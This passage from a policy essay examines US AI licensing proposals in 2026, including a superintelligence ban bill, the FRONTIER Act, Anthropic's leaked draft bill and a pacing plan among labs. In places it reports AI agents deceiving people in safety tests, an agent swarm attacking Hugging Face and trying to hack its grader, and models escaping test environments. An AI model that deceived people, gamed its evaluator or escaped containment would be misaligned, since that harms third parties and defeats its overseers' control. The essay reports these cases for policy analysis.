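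Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another president might have done the same. He mainly worries that a president could use the system to reward friends and punish enemies, for example by holding up one company's model while approving a competitor's. He thinks this is more than hypothetical because the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the department's attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

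The administration can point out that the order forbids mandatory licensing, that a developer may decline the review, and that the Commerce Department lifted its controls within three weeks. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The two sides disagree mostly about what would happen to a company that declined review. If it could still release its model without trouble, the review would be voluntary in practice. If it could expect an is-informed letter, the review would work as a license without published criteria or a right of appeal. No lab is publicly known to have declined. The two cases so far favor the critics, because OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted and then waited for the government's approval. They are only two cases, though, and both came in the month after the order, before officials had finished writing the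 framework.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill that relies on licensed auditors, wants a civilian agency in charge.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The text they released on September 23, 2026, combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a system of government approval.

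Sanders and Casar's early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The press described the later text as covering only systems that exceed human performance. A model that equals people at most tasks would be illegal under the first wording but not the second.

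The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That is no longer a large amount, since 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of a leading AI chip from 2022, would reach it in 12 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold. The pause would therefore stop many more companies than the three or four in the lead.

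It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. A developer would then have to submit its plans to the department before starting work, get approval before releasing a model to the public, and hold a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The bill thus covers all three stages at which a government could license AI, though submitting a plan is not quite the same as needing permission to train.

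Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar described a further ban, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes at least one of them, self-modification, as a warning sign for the department to watch, which would be a much milder rule than a ban. If the bill did ban any system able to deceive people, it might cover models already on the market. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 created fake online identities and sent deceptive emails to real people, although the testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards.

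People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors also say they are holding OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to the promises each made to stop or delay development if its safeguards fell behind.

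None of the leading labs endorsed the bill, but some of their employees did. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. These employees resemble Yandle's Baptists more than his bootleggers, since the bill would make their employers stop their most valuable work. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Other critics, some in the industry, objected to a pause that would bind American companies without an agreement that also bound China.

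Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and its sponsors released it without a bill number. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats swept the November midterm elections, so a new version might have a better chance, but Trump could still veto it.

### The five questions

OpenAI's chief executive asked for licensing in 2023, when no American law threatened the company, and Microsoft supported the idea. The government started the 2026 reviews itself, after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. By September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for more oversight than Trump wanted, but the Sanders-Casar bill came from progressive politicians and individual employees.

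Nobody outside the government and a few companies can yet say how much the industry shaped the 2026 framework. Three labs commented on a draft, which is ordinary practice for a new rule and less than the airlines did in 1938. Without the draft, the comments and the final text, we cannot compare what the labs wanted with what they got. Sanders and Casar sponsored a bill that no lab had an evident reason to write.

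It is also too early to say who gained. OpenAI and Google may have picked up some of Anthropic's customers in June, but OpenAI then had to delay its own model. An event study of the June letter cannot measure the effect on Anthropic, whose shares did not yet trade publicly. If the Sanders-Casar pause let companies keep selling models they had already released, it would work like a grandfather clause, because no newcomer could train a competing model until the department was ready.

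The public's protection is the hardest of the five to judge so far. Anthropic added safeguards while the controls were in force, which is some evidence that government pressure worked. The government has not published its findings from any review, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever caught a danger the developer missed.

New developers can still enter. The framework apparently exempts open models and most of the less advanced ones, and the government is not known to have turned anyone away permanently. But the process is secret and produces no public list of refusals, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusals were on record.

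## Licensed auditors: the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

On July 23, 2026, while the White House was reviewing new models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would license the auditors who check AI developers, but developers could still build and sell models without permission. In October Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately on Capitol Hill. The two texts cover many of the same subjects, so comparing them shows what changed when a company wrote rules for its own industry.

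### The state laws at stake

Both texts would override parts of three state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It also gives them 15 days to report a serious incident and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

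Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, partly because it would require what Anthropic and other leading labs already did. That could raise rivals' costs, but SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and Anthropic praised the exemption.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it in this table.

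| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register |
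| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The computing threshold is ten times the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin as saying that tying the rules to AI spending would limit them to a handful of companies and spare start-ups.

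A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the thresholds every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This is a weakness because the under secretary has to take better algorithms into account, and these let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing. That is a reason to lower the computing threshold, which only Congress could do.

Developers must report incidents such as the theft of a model's parameters, a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

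A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and pay a fee before it builds or operates a frontier model. This is registration, not licensing, because the bill gives the government no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement. Telegraph companies similarly filed an acceptance under the act of 1866.

### What the auditors would do

The bill describes two kinds of check. A compliance audit, which any competent and financially independent auditor could carry out, establishes whether a developer follows its own framework. Because a developer can comply perfectly with a bad framework, the largest developers would also need an assessment of whether their frameworks are good enough. Only a licensed "independent verification organization" could do this assessment, and it would have to report at least every six months.

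Under the auditor's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. Nobody has a settled way to estimate either, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The under secretary would reduce such disagreements by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

To get this safety license, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safeguards. It would lose the license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over disasters involving the models they assessed. That would attract auditors to a risky business but remove one reason to be careful.

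The assessments would not begin until a year after the government licensed its first auditor able to take on a client. If the government never licensed one, the largest developers would face only compliance audits. The states could not fill the gap, because the bill bars them from imposing their own rules on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting.

That ban on state rules protects every AI developer, including those too small for any of the federal duties. For large developers, the federal rules are mostly at least as strict as the state laws. For example, they would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and yearly audits would start a year after the act passed. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and probably keep their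 whistleblower laws.

### The power to suspend a model

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was using it only internally. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

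The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The department then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The secretary may issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable if the secretary makes a new finding of danger.
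4. The developer may challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

A developer that requested a hearing on the tenth day might wait until the fortieth for a decision, with its model off the market the whole time. No court could intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

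The section would also bar everyone in the executive branch, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the act had been in force in June, Anthropic could have argued in court that the export-control letter was illegal. The government could have replied that it acted for some other national security reason, so the limit might be easy to avoid.

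### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft in early June. It ran to 269 pages, and the sponsors opened a public inbox for comments, according to a generally favorable review, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Another co-sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. The sponsors' announcement doesn't name any AI company among the contributors, though companies could have used the inbox.

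The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also covered education, jobs, cybersecurity and research. The July bill kept only the rules for frontier developers, with several changes.

**Size tests.** The June draft counted only the previous year's revenue, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million. It would not have covered a start-up that had trained a frontier model and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, while its revenue was $10 million, then $20 million, then $40 million. Under the July bill, that start-up is a large developer because its revenue over the three years adds up to $70 million. A software company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $300 million on one frontier model would be in the top tier under the June draft and the bottom tier under the July bill.

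The June draft defined an audit as a single review of compliance and adequacy by a licensed organization. The July bill separated the compliance review from the adequacy review, so developers in the middle tier can use unlicensed auditors.

**Emergency orders.** The June draft's table of contents lists no power to suspend a model. The July bill has a detailed procedure for emergency orders. Its sponsors may have been responding to the export controls on Anthropic, which came ten days after the date on the June draft.

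The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The July ban has no end date but covers fewer subjects.

The July bill also dropped a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. So it was tougher than the June draft on emergencies and well-funded start-ups, but weaker on auditing and whistleblower protection.

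The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic published its own policy framework in June. It proposed that developers hire "qualified" independent evaluators and that any override of state law be "surgical", according to passages quoted in *Anthropic being a good citizen or pushing ideology?*. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court, preparing to go public, and watching Congress negotiate over state AI laws.

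Politico reported on October 16 that the company had also given lawmakers a draft bill. A spokesperson confirmed this and said the bill represented the proposals in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's name does not appear in the 37-page text. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found that the draft had no sponsor, an empty findings section, and blanks for some of the penalties. The last edit was on September 29, two months after the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

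| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Size test for the strictest duties | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | $500 million in revenue |
| Who may evaluate a lab's safeguards | Organizations with a government license | Organizations that register with the Commerce Department |
| How often | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
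| Who may stop a dangerous model | The commerce secretary, with court review afterward | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Harm that justifies stopping it | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| State laws | No state rules on risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting | The same, and no state may suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

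Anthropic's draft would let a lab pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

### The backlash and the reply

Within days, advocates of AI regulation called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The journalist Shakeel Hashim gave the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), reporting that evaluators could certify themselves because the draft sets no standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

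Hashim's second objection was that the draft would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court would have no duty to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. He thought the draft might make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

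The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards later, and it would override state laws, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim did think Anthropic's draft bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, because it had good provisions on labs' security and dealt with models that escape containment and the risks of AI systems doing AI research.

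Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had drafted the text for a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill. He said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He defended the court petition as a safeguard against abuse, comparing it to existing emergency procedures for workplace and chemical hazards, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

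Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with what Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Perhaps the draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would have left room for restrictions on other grounds.

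The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that workplace hazards do ordinary amounts of damage, whereas losing control of an AI system might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before any dispute over it was settled. He granted that the government had already done this to Anthropic in June, but he considered the ad hoc way it did so terrible and thought a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be better. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this, although its court review isn't quick.

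### What changed because a company wrote it

The loosest clause in Anthropic's draft bill covers evaluators. It forbids payment that depends on the result, but that doesn't make an evaluator independent, because the evaluator also wants the lab to hire it again in 180 days. The Factory Act of 1833 had the same weakness because it relied on surgeons to judge children's ages. Under the FRONTIER Act, labs would still choose their auditors, but a lenient auditor could lose its license and with it every client it was licensed to assess. Anthropic's own framework had called for qualified evaluators, but the bill didn't fully carry that over. The change would have helped every lab that needed an evaluator, not just Anthropic.

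The court petition would have helped whichever lab was most likely to build a model that alarmed the government, which in June was Anthropic. The company also had reason to prefer judges to officials. In March a federal judge had granted it a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes, and the Commerce Department's letter followed in June. But the preference is older than these disputes. A letter attributed to Anthropic, quoted in the 2024 discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, urged California to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" in an earlier safety bill. Under that approach, the state would punish companies that caused catastrophes instead of telling them in advance how to prevent them.

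The harm threshold got much of the publicity, including the headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But Anthropic did not devise it. Both texts use California's numbers of 50 people and $1 billion, as the June discussion draft had already done. Both also override state transparency, auditing and reporting rules. Anthropic added the ban on state suspensions.

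The size test in Anthropic's draft is the clause that could most easily hurt smaller rivals. A lab with $1 billion in yearly revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years would need only a yearly compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it would meet the same revenue test as the leaders. Anthropic may simply have copied the $500 million threshold used in both New York's law and the June discussion draft, rather than trying to raise rivals' costs. Loose standards for evaluators would also have kept those costs down.

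The provisions on containment and automated research point the other way, because they would have added to Anthropic's own duties. People who run a frontier lab know which failures are likely, and legislators may not, so the usual argument for letting an industry help draft its rules has some force here.

Anthropic used its draft more to limit what the government could do to frontier labs than to keep out new labs. If Congress had replaced the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's draft, the result would have resembled what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Railroad executives in the 1880s preferred a commission to the courts, and Anthropic preferred a court to an agency, but both favored the forum they expected to be harder to use against them.

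The FRONTIER Act is only a benchmark, though, and doesn't define the public interest. Someone who worries that a president might suspend one company's model to help another could reasonably prefer to involve a judge first. That worry doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves, which does nothing to prevent political abuse.

### The five questions

Members of both parties asked for the FRONTIER Act. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited a powerful AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Anthropic had been asking for federal rules since June, the month the bill's discussion draft came out and before the bill was introduced. Anthropic's own bill came later, when a stricter one was already before Congress, which suggests that the company was trying to avoid stricter rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different explanation on December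 7. He said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the result himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act revised their text in public, so anyone can compare the June and July versions. Anthropic's staff wrote their draft bill in private, but the leak let outsiders compare its wording with Congress's before any lawmaker had adopted it. Outsiders could not do this with the secret framework for release reviews.

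Neither text is law, so nobody has gained yet. Under either one, labs would gain a single set of national rules on these subjects. The FRONTIER Act would also create a group with an interest in regulation, the licensed auditors, whose largest clients would be required by law to hire them. The auditors might lobby for stricter licensing to keep out competitors.

The FRONTIER Act would probably protect the public better than Anthropic's draft bill, because its auditors could lose their licenses and the commerce secretary could act without waiting for a judge. But both advantages depend on the Commerce Department, and an administration that disliked the law could license few auditors and issue no orders.

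Neither bill requires permission to build or release a model, so new AI developers could enter the market freely. A new auditor would need a license under the FRONTIER Act but would only need to register under Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently saw the risk that licensing could keep new auditors out, because the bill orders Congress's auditors to report every year on barriers to entering the auditing business.

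## The leading labs' plan to slow down together

A lab that followed the safety rules in either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft bill could still improve its models as fast as it liked. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading labs slow down together, with Washington's permission. Critics called the plan a cartel.

### Why the labs want more time

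Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He believes this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. Small flaws in one generation of models could also grow as it builds the next.

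The second reason is an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Because these disclosures embarrassed the companies, they are better evidence than a forecast.

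In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter to ask labs to pause training for six months, but no lab did. Amodei thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He estimates that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

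A lab that slows down alone mostly changes who is in the lead. Each lab may also think it is more careful than its rivals and so should keep going. Some British mill owners had the same problem with shorter hours.

### The three steps

Amodei does not want to stop training. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, promising the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.
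2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

### The antitrust problem

The second step would require competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering their justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output.

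Suppose two labs each take in $40 billion a year and spend $30 billion developing new models. If one cuts that spending by $10 billion, it loses $15 billion in sales to the other, so neither cuts alone. If both cut by $10 billion and keep their customers, each earns an extra $10 billion, while the customers wait longer for better models. An agreement to cut together would be profitable even if the models posed no danger, so a court would have reason to be suspicious of it.

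The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. A lab that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, has made no agreement. The labs could each sign a contract with a shared auditor that tests models and triggers pauses. That is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal pact among the labs is riskiest. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, would also prove an illegal agreement.

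A safety justification might not protect the labs from antitrust liability. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mainly on outsiders, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

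Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver. He wrote that governments need only permit the labs' safety discussions, not take part in them, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). An American waiver would not apply in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from competition law in 2004.

Felstead suggests two other remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, could explain how they would treat safety agreements. Congress could also require labs to stop when a model crosses a set danger threshold. A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors, so such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI labs.

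### Altman, Musk and Sacks

Sam Altman said within a day that he agreed and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." On September 14 Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that labs did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly, which it can do without an agreement with other labs.

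President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*.

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser at the White House until March and still chairs his council of science advisers, told the labs to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, instead of government approval of models. He also disputed METR's independence, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026).

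Sacks was right that any lab could slow down on its own without a waiver. But he also wrote that the easiest course was for the labs to agree not to build superintelligence, and antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. The labs could not rely on his encouragement in court, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue.

Hanley and Rao shared Sacks's suspicion, calling the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

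### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to do the testing Anthropic already does.

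Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's engineers, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them more, they are no longer independent. The British factory inspectors of the 1830s dined with the mill owners, but the state paid them and they could prosecute.

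Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. Karpf's worry still applies, though, because Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given evaluators until a government makes that access mandatory.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

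- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, although its text includes the possibility that Congress or regulators will eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Because the accord has no legal force, it cannot protect the companies' meetings from antitrust law.

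Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Like Amodei's first step, the four layers include outside evaluators, but they do not limit the pace of development.

### Five principles for a law

By late November Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public. On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

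1. **Risk assessment.** A lab assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, must test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government may block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
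3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab must admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For example, a lab might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle amounts to a safety license for models, although the government would block dangerous models instead of approving every one. It is stricter than Anthropic's draft bill, which only required evaluators to register and let only a court stop a model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He may have been answering the draft's critics, or preparing for a Congress likely to pass something stricter.

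Anthropic also acted on its own. It adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, and it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage if competitors keep going, which counts against Karpf's suggestion that its commercial ambitions always come first.

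The principles had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, who expects Trump to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

### Compared with a railroad pool

Amodei's plan resembles the railroad pools of the 1870s and 1880s. In both, competitors agree to limit their rivalry and need government help to make the agreement hold.

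| | Railroad pool | Pacing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | End rate wars | Give safety work time to catch up |
| What members limit | Their shares of traffic or revenue | How fast they make models more capable |
| Verification | Weak, because members could hide rebates | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| Who may join | Railroads competing for the same traffic | Frontier labs in democracies, with other countries to follow |

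The difference in what members limit matters most to customers. A pool kept rates up, but labs that agreed only on pace could still compete on price. When the Civil Aeronautics Board fixed fares, airlines competed by adding flights. Labs that could not compete by improving their models might similarly cut prices, so customers would get cheaper models but wait longer for better ones.

Verification makes the plan more useful for safety and more effective as a cartel. Embedded evaluators would prevent much of the cheating that broke up the pools, so it matters whether they work for the public or for the labs, and what they have the power to report.

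Outsiders would put pressure on the plan, as new railroads did on the pools. A slowdown among American labs would help Chinese companies catch up, so Amodei proposes combining it with strict export controls on chips and measures against copying American models. His reasons include security, but the controls would also protect the labs that slowed down from competition.

### The five questions

The head of a leading lab asked for the slowdown, and two rivals endorsed it within a day. Labs may want it for safety, profit or both. Altman was willing to proceed without an antitrust exemption, which is some evidence that the exemption itself was not OpenAI's goal.

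Amodei wrote the three steps and the five principles. It is less clear who drafted the accord. It contains no new AI rules, which is unsurprising because the president who signed it with the companies' leaders opposed them.

Nobody has measurably gained from the accord so far. An enforced pace limit could save the leading labs a great deal of money, and the accord lets all six signers argue that Congress need not act.

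Anthropic's embedded evaluators, its six-week delay and a set of promises are all voluntary, and no law requires other labs to match them.

The plan has not kept any new firm out. A limit on the most capable models could even help newcomers catch up. But the limit would hurt them if the leading labs set its terms, or if it restricted how fast smaller labs could catch up.

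## Would licensing protect the public from AI?

The release reviews, the auditing bills and Amodei's pacing plan all assume that outside checks on AI developers would make the public safer. A safety license is the strictest of these checks, and it protects people only under four conditions:

- **Timing.** The harm comes after the step that needs a license, so that refusing permission prevents it.
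- **Detection.** Testers can find dangerous behavior before they approve a model.
- **Capacity.** The regulator has enough skilled staff to judge an application and enough power to refuse it.
- **Coverage.** Models that never went through the process, including foreign ones, do not pose the same danger.

Pilot licensing came close to meeting all four. A bad pilot endangers passengers only after takeoff, an examiner can watch the pilot fly, and the Commerce Department could refuse a certificate. Licensing fell short on coverage, because barnstormers who stayed within one state needed no license.

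### Harm before release

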